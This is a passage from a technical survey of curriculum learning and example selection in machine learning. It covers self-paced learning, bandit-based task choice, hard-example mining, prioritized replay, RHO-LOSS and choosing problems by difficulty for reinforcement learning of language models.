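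The student has to match the teacher's weights on the relevant inputs and shrink its own weights on the irrelevant ones. Its accuracy is 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(c/√(1 + Δq)), where c is the cosine similarity between student and teacher on the relevant inputs, q is the squared size of the student's irrelevant weights relative to its relevant ones, and Δ is the variance of the irrelevant inputs. With c = 0.9 and q = 1, accuracy is 85.6% on easy examples (Δ = 0) but 72.0% on hard ones (Δ = 1). If the student's irrelevant weights shrank to zero, q would be 0 and accuracy would be 85.6% on both.

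When the student saw each example only once, and Saglietti and colleagues had tuned the other settings for each order, easy-first order beat random order in every case they tested. It mostly sped up learning and had little effect on final accuracy. Hardest-first order was best in one region, with small data sets and few easy examples. In another region, both orders beat random order. Hardest-first order may help because the noise in the hard examples is always disruptive, so saving the clean examples for last can be better. Hardest-first order could also win when the student's initial weights were too large, so a badly tuned experiment could favour either order.

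When the student trained to convergence on the easy examples and then on the hard ones, the curriculum had no benefit. The loss is convex, so the second set alone determined the final weights. To make the first stage affect the final weights, Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty of (γ/2)‖W₂ − W₁‖² to the second stage, where W₁ is the solution from the first stage, W₂ is the current weights, and γ is the strength of the penalty.

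In the one-weight case above, suppose the easy stage ends at w = 1 and the later loss is (w − 2)². With γ = 2, the penalty makes the second stage end at w = 1.5 instead of 2, so the final weight depends on the order of training. This helps only if the first solution contains something worth keeping.

Starting with easy examples changes the result in the teacher-student model. The irrelevant inputs are zero in these examples, so the data has no effect on their weights, and ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks those weights to zero. The elastic penalty then keeps them small while the student trains on the noisier examples.

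With this penalty, easy-first order reached a higher final accuracy than training on all the data at once. The benefit was largest when few inputs were relevant and the share of easy examples roughly matched the share of relevant inputs. When more than half the inputs were relevant, splitting the data could do harm. Hardest-first order with the penalty also usually beat the baseline, so some of the gain comes from the penalty and the two-stage training rather than from starting with easy examples.

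Saglietti and colleagues tried the same approach on pairs of CIFAR-10 images placed side by side. The label described only the left image, and the contrast of the right image set the difficulty. Training on easy pairs first, with the penalty, improved accuracy on hard pairs, particularly when a large share of the pairs were easy. The images were real, but the network had only one layer, so the experiment did not test deep networks.

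*A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) used optimal control, a branch of mathematics for finding the best sequence of actions, to search over all possible orders of easy and hard examples in nearly the same model. Half the examples were easy, and the student saw each example once. With a constant learning rate and no weight decay, the best schedule was easy, then hard, then easy again. With strong weight decay, the best schedule started with the hardest examples, because the decay already suppressed the irrelevant weights enough.

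When Mignacco and Mori optimized the learning rate together with the order of examples, easy-to-hard became the best order in every setting they considered, and the error fell well below that of any schedule with a constant learning rate. The best learning rate dropped sharply at the switch from easy to hard examples. A constant learning rate can therefore hide the benefit of a curriculum.

They also trained a convolutional network on cluttered CIFAR-10 images, and an easy-hard-easy order beat both easy-first and hardest-first orders. This suggests that the pattern is not limited to single-layer networks, but it is not evidence that an easy-hard-easy order beats a random one.

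### Finding the relevant bits of a parity

Parity problems give the clearest proof that a curriculum can save training steps on a non-convex problem. Each input is a list of d bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network must learn which k bits determine the label. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) compared training on random batches with training that starts on sparse inputs, in which most bits are +1.

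Suppose there are six bits and the label is the product of bits 1, 3 and 4. A dense input such as (−1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1) has the label +1, because the two relevant −1s cancel. Of the 20 possible sets of three bits, 12 would give the same label. A sparse input with a −1 only in position 1 has the label −1, which leaves the 10 sets that contain bit 1. The two examples rule out similar numbers of sets, but the sparse one shows directly that bit 1 is relevant. With five more inputs of this kind, one for each remaining position, a learner can easily read off all the relevant bits.

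Gradient descent depends on this kind of signal from individual bits. If every bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability and k is at least 2, no single bit correlates with the label. If the bits have an average value of μ, the covariance with the label is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) for a relevant bit and zero for an irrelevant one. With k = 3 and μ = 0.8, so that one bit in ten is −1, the covariance for a relevant bit is 0.23. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, doesn't depend on this signal and can find the relevant bits from about d dense examples.

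Abbe and colleagues assume that a small fraction ρ of the data is sparse and the rest is dense. Their curriculum trains the first layer of a two-layer network on the sparse inputs, then the second layer on all the data. It reaches any fixed accuracy in roughly d steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without a curriculum, if ρ is about d^(−3−δ) for some δ > 0 and k is at least 6, a fully connected network of similar size needs at least about d^(1+δ) steps. With δ = 1, that is roughly d steps with the curriculum and at least about d² without it. In random batches, the dense inputs obscure the signal from the few sparse ones.

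The assumptions are very restrictive. For d = 100 and δ = 1, only about one input in 100 million is sparse. The lower bound also requires batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples, or 10¹⁶, and it applies to gradient descent with added noise. There is no matching proof for ordinary gradient descent. The first result uses a special loss function and trains the layers separately. The curriculum reduces the number of training steps but not necessarily the amount of data needed, because finding rarer sparse inputs means searching through more examples.

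Experiments under more ordinary conditions showed a similar pattern. Abbe and colleagues trained all layers of a network with four hidden layers on a five-bit parity with 100-bit inputs, where each bit of a sparse input had a 1% chance of being −1. They varied ρ, the share of sparse inputs, from 0.0001 to 0.5. Training with the curriculum took a constant number of steps, while training in random order took more steps as sparse inputs became rarer. When half the data was sparse, the curriculum did harm. The curriculum most reduced the number of training examples needed at ρ = 0.01. With a million examples, the network could learn the parity even from dense inputs alone.

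The curriculum did not help with every related problem. It helped when the target was the sum of a five-bit product and half of a six-bit product that contained the same five bits. When the two products shared no bits, it helped only with the five-bit one. When the target combined a two-bit and a six-bit product, it helped very little. Training first on sparse inputs therefore seems to help mainly with the simplest part of the target.

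The parity result is about how fast a network learns. After about d steps, a network trained with a curriculum can be accurate while one trained without it is still close to guessing. The test inputs come from the same mixture as the training data, so the result does not show that a curriculum helps with problems harder than any in training. The theorems on regression, reweighting and irrelevant inputs don't address that claim either.

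Abbe and colleagues could prove a separation because they had both a guarantee for training with a curriculum and a limit on training without one. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) gives a weaker kind of result for models that improve by training repeatedly on their own output. Under certain conditions, an easy-to-hard curriculum has a higher guaranteed minimum final performance than the baseline. The baseline could still do better in practice, since its actual performance may be well above its guaranteed minimum. But the paper reports that the conditions closely followed the trends in simulations and were consistent with gains on mathematical reasoning tasks.

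## Letting the model set the pace

A fixed curriculum can't respond if a model learns faster or slower than expected. From 2010, researchers tried choosing examples based on the model's loss or progress. Most of the results below date from 2010 to 2020 and come from models far smaller than today's.

### Self-paced learning

Most data sets come without a difficulty ranking, and what looks easy to a person may not be easy for an algorithm. In *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010) therefore used the model's current loss as the difficulty score. They called the method self-paced learning.

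Let Lᵢ(w) be the loss on example i when the model has weights w, and let vᵢ be 1 if the example is in the training pool and 0 if it isn't. Leaving aside a term that keeps the weights small, the method minimizes

Σ vᵢLᵢ(w) − λ Σ vᵢ

over both w and v. With the first sum alone, the best choice would be an empty pool with a total loss of zero. The second sum subtracts λ for every example in the pool, so including an example lowers the total exactly when its loss is below λ.

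Finding the best w and v together is hard, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Keep w fixed, and select every example whose loss is below λ.
2. Keep the selection fixed, and train the model on the selected examples.
3. Repeat both steps until the objective stops improving, then raise λ.
4. Stop when the pool contains every example and further training no longer helps.

Kumar and colleagues took the initial weights from a short run of ordinary training. They set λ so that more than half the examples started in the pool, then raised it by 30% at a time.

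Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.5.

| λ | Losses of the selected examples | Objective | Sum of min(L, λ) over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 1.4 − 3.0 = −1.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | all four | 3.9 − 12.0 = −8.1 | 3.9 |

The table keeps the losses fixed to show the selection rule, but in a real run they change during training. Training on the two easiest examples might lower the loss of 0.9 to 0.45, and that example would then join the pool while λ was still 0.5. An example can also leave the pool if its loss rises.

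Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with hidden variables, such as the position of an animal in a photograph labelled only with its species. The standard algorithm repeatedly guesses the hidden variables and trains on all the examples. Bad early guesses can trap it in a poor solution. In one task, the model had to recognize DNA sequences that bind to a given protein. The standard algorithm ended with a 50% test error, no better than chance, in 18 of 100 runs, while self-paced learning did so in one.

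The benefit came mostly from avoiding these failures. On four of the five proteins, the two methods' average test errors were within 0.6 points of each other, while on the fifth they were 35.4% and 30.8%. Self-paced learning was slower on three of the four tasks, taking an average of 53 minutes on handwritten digits, compared with 18 for the standard algorithm. The experiments didn't include random pools of the same size, so it's unclear how much selecting easy examples contributed.

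### Training on a capped loss

For fixed weights, an example adds either L − λ to the objective, if it is in the pool, or 0. The algorithm picks the smaller of the two, which equals min(L, λ) − λ. Over n examples, the objective is therefore

Σ min(Lᵢ(w), λ) − nλ.

The term nλ doesn't depend on the weights, so for a given λ, self-paced learning is the same as training on all the examples with each loss capped at λ. In the table, the capped losses at λ = 0.5 add up to 1.5, and subtracting 4 × 0.5 gives the objective of −0.5.

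*What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* (Meng, Zhao and Jiang, 2015) proved this for a wider class of methods that allow weights between 0 and 1. The effective loss is the area under the weight curve from zero to the example's loss, L. For example, if the weight falls in a straight line from 1 at zero loss to 0 at λ, the effective loss is L − L²/(2λ) until L reaches λ, and stays at λ/2 after that. Statisticians already used losses of this shape for data with outliers.

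The cap explains why the method resists wrong labels. The capped loss is flat above λ, so an example with a loss above λ has no gradient and doesn't move the weights. At λ = 1, the example with a loss of 2.5 has no effect on training. This helps if its label is wrong, but a rare, correctly labelled example with the same loss has no effect either, and the model may never learn it.

To see the problem, suppose a model with one weight must fit the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4 by least squares. The best weight is 0 if the 4 is a typing error and 1, the average, if the 4 is correct. The loss on the 4 is 16 when the weight is 0 and 9 when the weight is 1. With a loss threshold of λ = 10, a run that starts at 0 leaves out the 4 and stays at 0, while a run that starts at 1 includes it and stays at 1. Both runs end at 0 if λ is between 1 and 9, and both end at 1 if λ is above 16.

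Ordinary least squares has a single minimum here, so the cap created a new one. The result depends on λ and the starting weight. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) proves that self-paced learning converges to critical points of the capped objective under mild conditions, but a critical point may not be the best solution.

Raising λ far enough removes the cap and brings mislabelled examples back into training. λ has to stop growing before it reaches their losses to keep them out. The best schedules of Wu and colleagues similarly left out mislabelled images for the whole run. The right stopping point depends on how many labels are wrong, which is usually unknown.

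### Adding prior knowledge

*Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2015) combines the model's losses with knowledge available before training, for example by restricting the selection. Suppose someone knows that the label of the example with loss 0.4 is less reliable than that of the example with loss 0.9. The restriction could then let the algorithm select the first only together with the second. At λ = 0.5, selecting both would raise the objective by 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3, so the algorithm selects neither. It selects both once λ passes 0.65.

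Prior knowledge can also counter the tendency to select many similar easy examples. *Self-Paced Learning with Diversity* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2014) adds a term to the objective so that it favours examples that are diverse as well as easy.

Meng and colleagues tested the value of prior knowledge on 91,223 YouTube videos in 239 categories. The training labels were unreliable, because a video counted as an example of a category whenever the category's name appeared in the video's title or other text. They supplied prior knowledge by grouping the videos by topic and giving more weight to groups closer to the centre of the category. They measured mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks the relevant videos above the others.

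| Method | Precision in the top 5 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all videos | 0.782 | 0.469 |
| Self-paced learning | 0.793 | 0.414 |
| Self-paced learning with prior knowledge | 0.889 | 0.533 |

Without prior knowledge, self-paced learning was slightly better on the top five videos but clearly worse over the whole ranking. One would expect this from a model that learned the typical examples and neglected the unusual ones, though Meng and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They also didn't try the topic ranking without self-paced learning, so that ranking alone may account for much of the gain.

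### Learning the weights

Alternating between selection and full training is impractical for a deep network because each round of training can take many thousands of steps. *MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the fixed rule with a second network that assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each example in a batch. Its inputs are the example's loss, the difference between that loss and a running average for recent batches, the label, and the percentage of training completed.

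MentorNet learns from a small data set in which someone has marked each label as right or wrong. It is trained to give an example a weight of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. During the first 20% of the main network's training, it drops examples at random rather than weighting them, while the main network picks up simple patterns and its predictions settle. The verified labels can come from a different data set than the target data. A MentorNet trained on part of CIFAR-10 also worked on CIFAR-100.

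If the learned weight always falls as the loss rises, the resulting loss again flattens out, by the same area argument. But MentorNet can also learn other rules, including one that favours examples with a high loss. Jiang and colleagues reported the best published result at the time on WebVision, a set of 2.2 million images with natural label errors.

That result supports MentorNet as a way to handle wrong labels. It isn't good evidence for easy-to-hard order, because the weighting network learned to recognize correct labels, not easy examples, and had information that ordinary training lacks. Later tests by Weber and colleagues are a reason for caution on clean data, where their own learned teacher gave no benefit over a well-tuned baseline.

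### Competence-based pacing

Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, developed the translation curriculum whose gains in speed and quality surveys often cite. They defined a model's competence, c(t), as the fraction of the sorted data available at step t. Their best version was

c(t) = min(1, √(t(1 − c₀²)/T + c₀²)),

where c₀ is the starting fraction and T is the step at which all the data becomes available.

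As the pool grows, each new sentence appears in fewer batches. To compensate, Platanios and colleagues made the pool grow at a rate inversely proportional to its size, so that dc/dt = P/c for some constant P. The solution is c² = 2Pt + c₀², and requiring c(T) = 1 gives the square-root formula.

With c₀ = 0.01 and T = 20,000, competence at step 5,000 is √(0.25 × 0.9999 + 0.0001), or about 0.50. Half the data is therefore available after a quarter of the curriculum. With a linear pace, only 26% would be available.

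Despite its name, this measure of competence depends only on the step number, so a model that has learned nothing by step 5,000 still gets half the data. The method is a fixed pacing function. To choose its length, T, Platanios and colleagues first trained a model without a curriculum and set T to the step at which it reached about 90% of its final BLEU score.

They ranked sentences by length or by rarity, the sum of −log(frequency) over a sentence's words. The table gives BLEU scores for transformers, and its curriculum column uses the rarity ranking and the square-root pace. A learning-rate schedule here means that the rate starts low, rises and then falls.

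| Translation task | Sentence pairs | No curriculum, constant learning rate | No curriculum, learning-rate schedule | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 28.06 | 29.77 | 29.81 |
| French to English | 224,000 | 34.05 | 34.88 | 35.83 |
| English to German | 4.5 million | below 2 | 27.95 | 30.16 |

Much of the gain on the small data sets depends on whether the baseline used a learning-rate schedule. The curriculum runs on those sets used a constant rate. For Vietnamese, the curriculum was 1.75 points ahead of a baseline with the same constant rate, but only 0.04 ahead of one with a schedule. For French, the lead fell from 1.78 to 0.95. Platanios and colleagues presented the curriculum as a simpler alternative to tuning a schedule, and these results support that claim better than they support a large gain in quality. The German result is stronger because the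 2.2-point gain is over a baseline with a schedule.

The curriculum reached the baseline's final score in 31% to 55% of the training time, not counting the full baseline run needed to set T. Recurrent networks, an older type of translation model, gained less. On English to German, the same curriculum raised their BLEU from 26.53 to 26.62. The comparison didn't include a random curriculum, so some of the benefit may come from starting on a small pool.

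Later translation work tried to measure competence directly. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) argues that a fixed formula may not suit small data sets, where models improve slowly at first. It estimates competence from the model's performance on held-out sentences instead. *Norm-Based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports a speed-up of 2.5 times for the square-root method on a large Chinese–English data set, and 3.33 times for a version with different measures of difficulty and competence.

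### Learning progress as a signal

Another way to choose the next task is to pick the one on which the model is improving fastest. A low loss is a poor reason to keep training on a task, because it means the model can already do it. The model makes little progress on tasks it has mastered or on tasks far beyond it, so choosing by progress should favour those in between.

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks from several options and sees the payoff only of the one it picked. Here the options are N tasks and the payoff is learning progress. Their algorithm, Exp3.S, keeps a score sₖ for each task:

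1. Set every score to zero.
2. Give task k the probability πₖ = (1 − ε)e^(sₖ)/Σe^(sⱼ) + ε/N. The ε term ensures that no task disappears entirely.
3. Draw a task, then train on a batch from it.
4. Measure progress, for example as the loss on the batch before the update minus the loss after it, and divide by the processing time.
5. Rescale the result to a reward r between −1 and 1, using the 20th and 80th percentiles of past results as the end points.
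6. Add ηr/πₖ to the score of the chosen task, where η is a step size. Dividing by πₖ makes up for how seldom the algorithm picks unlikely tasks.
7. Blend the scores slightly, so that a neglected task can recover, and return to step 2.

Suppose there are three tasks, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1. Each task starts with a probability of 1/3. If the first draw earns a reward of 1, the drawn task's score increases by 0.1 × 1/(1/3) = 0.3, and its probability rises to about 40%, ignoring the blending. Graves and colleagues used η = 0.001, so their probabilities moved much more slowly.

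Measuring progress on the training batch biases the measurement toward tasks with noisy gradients. For small steps, the expected drop in loss on that batch is proportional to the average squared gradient, while true progress on the task depends on the square of the average gradient. If a task's gradients are always 2, both quantities are 4. If they alternate between +3 and −3, they average to zero and the model learns nothing, but the average squared gradient is 9, so the bandit would choose this task over the first. Measuring on a fresh batch from the same task removes the bias but adds noise.

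The biased signal was the most consistent under ordinary training. On 20 simple question-answering tasks, it helped the network learn faster and complete more tasks, while the fresh-batch version helped less. Several other signals did the same as uniform sampling or worse.

Graves and colleagues also trained networks to copy a sequence several times, with 169 combinations of length and number of repeats. Training only on the hardest combination failed completely. Sampling uniformly from all 169 worked, but took about twice as long as choosing tasks with the best signal, which measured the growth in the network's complexity. They called uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark" and suggested that the tasks with the fastest progress dominate the gradients anyway, which creates an implicit curriculum.

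### Forgetting and noisy estimates

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler bandit rule. After each round on a task, the reward r is the change in the model's score since the last round on that task. The running estimate of progress, Q, becomes αr + (1 − α)Q, where α controls how quickly old results fade. The algorithm usually picks the task with the largest absolute value of Q, and sometimes a random one. Because it uses the absolute value, it also returns to tasks whose scores are falling, which protects against forgetting. With α = 0.5 and a starting Q of 0, a rise from 40% to 50% gives Q = 0.05 and a fall from 90% to 80% gives Q = −0.05, so both tasks get the same priority.

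"Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning" tested algorithms that choose training tasks automatically. In one experiment, a network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits. When one setting controlled the maximum length of both numbers, the algorithms beat uniform sampling and the best hand-made curriculum. When the two lengths varied separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling was competitive. In a Minecraft maze experiment, an agent trained only on the final maze made no progress, and one trained on a uniform mix of five stages learned slowly. The automatic curriculum did about as well as the hand-made one. Each result was an average of three runs.

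Progress is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two noisy scores. If a model's accuracy is near 50% and each test has 100 questions, the difference between two test results has a standard error of about 7 points, so a real gain of one point would be undetectable. With 5,000 questions per test, the standard error is still one point. Matiisen and colleagues reduced the noise by fitting a line through several recent scores, but the more scores the line covers, the longer it takes to detect a change.

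A progress signal can also fail when the model succeeds at none of the tasks it tries, because every progress estimate is then zero. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) reports that an agent with an improved progress-based teacher never earned a positive return on a series of obstructed mazes. On number addition, the model learned from significantly fewer examples under a rule that tracked its mastery of each task than under the progress-based rules.

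### Later use

Self-paced learning spread well beyond its original setting. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapted it to agents that learn from rewards, and *STaSy* (2022) used it to train a model that generates synthetic tables. Bandit teachers also remained in use. *Curriculum optimization for low-resource speech recognition* (2022) combined Exp3.S with the fresh-batch measure of progress, and researchers have since applied bandit schedulers to the reinforcement learning of language models.

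## Training on the hardest examples first or most

The model has the least left to learn from the examples with the lowest loss, which are the ones self-paced learning starts with. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of q and trains on the standard loss, −log q. The gradient at its output has size 1 − q, which is 0.01 when q = 0.99 and 0.8 when q = 0.2, so 80 examples of the first kind change the network about as much as one of the second. Every example takes the same amount of computation, so if the model has already learned most of the data, training in random order wastes most of the computation.

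Hard-example mining trains the model more often on the examples it currently gets wrong. An anti-curriculum mainly changes the order of the examples, putting the hardest first according to a fixed ranking. Wu and colleagues found that anti-curricula gave no benefit on images, but that result doesn't apply to hard-example mining.

### Too much background in object detection

An object detector has to find every object in an image and draw a box around each one. Many detectors do this by classifying thousands of candidate regions, nearly all of which are background. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, give ratios of background to objects from about 70:1 to 100,000:1. Since the 1990s, researchers had dealt with this imbalance by training a detector, adding its false alarms to the training set and training again.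 That is too slow for deep networks, because training would have to stop during each search for false alarms.

Shrivastava and colleagues moved the search into the training step:

1. Take two images, with about 4,000 candidate regions between them, and compute the loss on every region.
2. Sort the regions by loss. If two overlap heavily, drop the one with the lower loss.
3. Update the network on the 128 regions with the highest loss.

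On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs, training on only the hardest image regions raised mean average precision from 67.2% to 69.9%. The baseline already used hand-made rules to limit easy background. Training on 2,048 regions at a time without discarding the easy ones, and with a retuned learning rate, reached 68.7%. Easy regions have small gradients, so discarding them added only about one point more. Discarding them also increased the time per step from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds, and the comparison used equal numbers of steps, not equal time.

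Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept all the regions but reduced the loss on easy ones. Their focal loss is

FL = −(1 − q)^γ log q,

where γ sets how strongly it discounts easy examples. With γ = 2 and q = 0.9, the ordinary loss of 0.105 shrinks by a factor of 100. At q = 0.1 it shrinks by only 19%. Suppose an image has 1,000 background regions with q = 0.9 and one object with q = 0.1. The object accounts for 2% of the total ordinary loss but 64% of the total focal loss.

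On COCO, a harder set of photographs, the focal loss reached an average precision of 36.0, while online hard-example mining reached between 24.0 and 32.8 depending on its settings. A smaller network improved from 31.1 to 34.0 when the focal loss replaced an ordinary class-weighted loss. Easy examples vastly outnumber hard ones in this task, and the benefit may be smaller where they are less dominant.

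Lin and colleagues point out that the focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss. It gives almost no weight to examples with a very low loss, whereas the capped loss of self-paced learning excludes those with a very high loss.

### Sampling hard examples without changing the objective

Training mostly on hard examples also changes the objective, because the model minimizes its loss on a harder data set. Importance sampling corrects for this by drawing example i with probability P(i) and multiplying its gradient by 1/(N·P(i)), where N is the number of examples. The average update is then the same as under uniform sampling.

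Suppose four examples have gradients of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7, which average 1. Under uniform sampling, every update is either far too small or far too large. Sampling in proportion to gradient size picks the last example 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. To correct for the uneven sampling, each gradient is divided by four times its example's probability, which makes every update equal to the average: 3.7/(4 × 0.925) = 1 and 0.1/(4 × 0.025) = 1. This makes the updates less noisy without changing the objective. Some noise remains in practice because real gradients point in many directions. Measuring all of them would take more computation than it saves, so practical methods use approximations.

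Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, used a partial correction in reinforcement learning. Their agent stores its past experiences as transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and trains on them repeatedly. The error δ of a transition is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, discounted because it lies in the future, minus the estimated value of the state before it. A large error means that the outcome was surprising. The agent replays transition i with probability

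P(i) = dᵢ^α / Σ dₖ^α, where dᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε,

and multiplies its update by (1/(N·P(i)))^β, rescaled so that no weight exceeds 1. The small constant ε keeps every transition in play. With α = 0 the sampling is uniform, and with β = 1 the correction is complete.

For their main version, Schaul and colleagues set α to 0.6 and raised β from 0.4 to 1 during training. The agent then replays a transition with ten times the error of another about four times as often. At first, each replay of the higher-error transition has 57% of the weight of a replay of the other, so its total weight is about 2.3 times as large. By the end, each replay has a quarter of the weight and the totals are equal, but the agent learns from the higher-error transition in smaller, more frequent steps.

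Prioritized experience replay raised the median score across 57 Atari games from 111% to 128% of human level and beat uniform replay on 42 of them. It matched uniform replay's best median performance in 38% of the training time. It is still used, for example in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Order and frequency in translation

In *An Empirical Exploration of Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2018) varied both the order and the frequency of training examples. They divided 151,627 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks into five groups by difficulty. One schedule started with the easiest group and added harder ones, and another did the reverse. Two more began in easy-first order but later used hard sentences more often. One of these added a second copy of the hardest group,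 and the other repeatedly removed the two easiest groups and put them back.

In translation experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training on the hardest examples first sometimes gave the best results, but no schedule was best throughout. Some curricula reached the usual translation quality sooner, and the results depended heavily on the difficulty score, the schedule and other settings. The way the examples were grouped by difficulty may explain some of this variation. Zhang and colleagues divided the groups at natural breaks in the scores, so a hard-first run started with 5,459 sentence pairs (4% of the data) under one score and 30,806 (20%) under another.

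### When a high loss means a bad example

An example can have a high loss because its label is wrong, and this becomes a bigger problem as the model improves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are mislabelled, and the model hasn't memorized the wrong labels. When it classifies 80% of the other 900 correctly, 180 correctly labelled images and the 100 mislabelled ones have a high loss, so 36% of the high-loss images are mislabelled. At 99%, only 9 correctly labelled images still have a high loss, and the mislabelled share rises to 92%.

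In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) corrupted some of the labels in controlled experiments. Methods that selected examples by loss or gradient size overwhelmingly picked examples with corrupted labels, and performance suffered severely.

Correctly labeled outliers can also have a high loss, but they are so unusual that learning them may do little for test accuracy. Other examples are unlearnable because the outcome is random. An agent that bets on coin flips will keep making large errors, and prioritized replay will keep returning to them. Schaul and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and tried ranking transitions by how much the error had changed since the last replay, but this did no better in early tests. They noted that their games were nearly deterministic, so the results may not hold for noisy tasks.

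### Subtracting the loss that would remain anyway

Mindermann and colleagues proposed a fix called reducible holdout loss selection, or RHO-LOSS. Before the main run, they train a small model on held-out data and record its loss on every training example. That recorded loss estimates how much loss would remain on the example after learning from other data. At each step of the main run, the method draws a large random batch, subtracts each example's recorded loss from the main model's current loss on it, and trains on the examples with the largest difference.

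The following numbers are invented, but they show how the rule works.

| Example | Current loss | Loss of the held-out model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy: a shirt labelled as a dress | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Redundant: a typical shirt, already learned | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Useful: a shirt style not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Selecting by high loss would pick the noisy example first, and self-paced learning would pick the redundant one. RHO-LOSS picks the useful one.

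The justification comes from Bayes' rule. The best example to train on is the one that most improves predictions on the held-out data, but finding it directly would mean training on each candidate separately. For an ideal Bayesian learner, this improvement equals the amount by which learning the held-out data would lower the loss on the candidate, which is much easier to estimate. Mindermann and colleagues then made three approximations: they used ordinary gradient descent instead of Bayesian inference, trained the reference model on the held-out data alone, and made it smaller than the main model.

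On Clothing-1M, which contains over a million clothing images from the web with unreliable labels, RHO-LOSS reached the target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than random order, and its final accuracy was 2% higher. The experiments used the same reference model, which was only 62% accurate, for 40 runs of each of five architectures.

Counting steps leaves out the computation used to select examples. A forward pass takes at most about a third of the computation of a full training step on the same data. If the large batch is ten times the size of the training batch, selection adds about 3.3 times the computation of the update, and an 18-fold saving in steps becomes about a fourfold saving in computation. Extra machines can do the selection in parallel, which shortens the run but doesn't remove the extra computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a re-test on language models, includes selection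 in the computation it counts for its main results. It leaves out training the reference model and running it over the training set, because these are done once and many runs can share them.

RHO-LOSS also treats outliers much like noisy examples, because the held-out data contains few examples similar to them. This helps if outliers are rare in the test data too. But if the rare cases are important, RHO-LOSS can leave them unlearned, just as the capped loss in self-paced learning can.

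Other researchers have applied the same subtraction to replay in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) and to language models in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023).

### Which examples to keep

Data pruning removes examples permanently instead of changing how often they appear in training. According to *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), it is best to keep the hard examples when the initial dataset is large and the easy ones when it is small.

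The theory behind training on hard examples comes from another teacher-student model, in which examples are harder the closer they lie to the teacher's boundary between the classes. A few easy examples show the student roughly which side of the boundary each class is on. After that, more easy examples add little, and the student needs hard ones to locate the boundary exactly.

The teacher's labels in this model are correct by definition, so a hard example is never a labelling error. In a large web data set, keeping the hardest examples could also keep the mislabelled ones.

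### Spending a budget on the hardest problems

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested which problems to choose when the budget covers only a tenth of them. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. For each problem, the model produces a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

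They estimated difficulty from the original model's success rate, with five attempts per problem on GSM8K. They then trained on the easiest 10%, the hardest 10% or a random 10% of problems, using the same number of updates each time. The table shows the gains in GSM8K test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest 10% | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
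| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Pikus and colleagues emphasize the gap between training on hard problems and training on easy ones, which exceeds 30 points for two of the models. But someone without difficulty scores would choose problems at random, and training on the hardest problems beat training on a random sample by only 1 to 5 points. The results are stronger evidence against choosing easy problems than for seeking out the hardest. On a second task, tracking objects as they change places, the hardest problems beat random selection by 4 to 15 points, but the test had only 125 problems.

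The models learned little from the easiest problems because their answers were nearly always all correct. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, only 3.7% of training steps on the easiest set had both right and wrong answers, compared with 34.1% on the hardest set. Llama started with lower accuracy, so even its easiest problems produced mixed results 21% of the time, and its four gains, including the one for medium difficulty, were close together.

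Pikus and colleagues also report better performance on problems harder than those in training. On 15 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 33.3% to 40.0% after training on the hardest set. That is one more question solved, which is too little to support the claim.

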